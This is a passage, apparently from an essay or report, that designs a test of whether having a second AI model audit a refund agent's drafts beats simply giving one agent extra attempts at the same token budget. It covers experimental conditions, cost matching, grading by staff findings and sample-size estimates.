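| Extra attempts | The same model drafts the refund again, and the controller pays only if enough drafts agree | – |
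| Self-check | The same model checks the draft in the same conversation | A check replaces further attempts |
| Fresh context | The same model checks the draft in a new session | The checker can't see the earlier conversation |
| Different model | Another model checks the draft in a new session | The model changes |

The refund agent and every checker would have the same checklist, order record and tools. Any coded gates would run in all four conditions. After a rejection, the controller would allow one revision and one more check, then abstain. The shop would also repeat the test with the two models' roles swapped, which Song's comparison at equal numbers of review calls did not do.

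*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) recommends comparing a team with the best single agent using the same total number of tokens, both read and written. Suppose a draft takes 6,000 tokens and a check takes 4,000, and the auditor rejects a quarter of the drafts. Each rejection adds a revision and another check, which together take 10,000 tokens, so the audited system averages 6,000 + 4,000 + 0.25 × 10,000 = 12,500 tokens. A single agent could make two attempts with about the same number, 12,000.

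If the audited system beats three attempts, extra attempts can't explain its advantage. If it doesn't beat two, the auditor doesn't justify the tokens it uses. If it beats two but not three, the comparison needs a closer match in token use. If the models have different prices, the shop should make the same comparison by monetary cost. It should also use a separate set of requests to choose the strongest single-agent method, which might be one longer attempt, so that a lucky result doesn't decide the baseline.

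The shop would grade each refund against the staff's findings, and no model that drafted or checked a refund would grade it. The shop would count correct payments, wrong payments and withheld cases separately. Before the test, it would decide how many withheld correct refunds are as bad as one wrong payment.

The test would need up to about 350 wrong drafts to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 60% detection rate from a 70% one. Collecting that many would take roughly 1,200 requests if 30% of drafts are wrong, or 3,500 if only 10% are. With 1,200 requests, the 840 or so correct drafts would also be enough to distinguish a 5% false rejection rate from a 10% one. The errors should be the agent's own rather than planted, and repeated runs of one request should count as a single case. To find out whether the result holds beyond refunds, the same test would have to be run on other work, including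 tasks where the checker can run something and tasks where it can only read.
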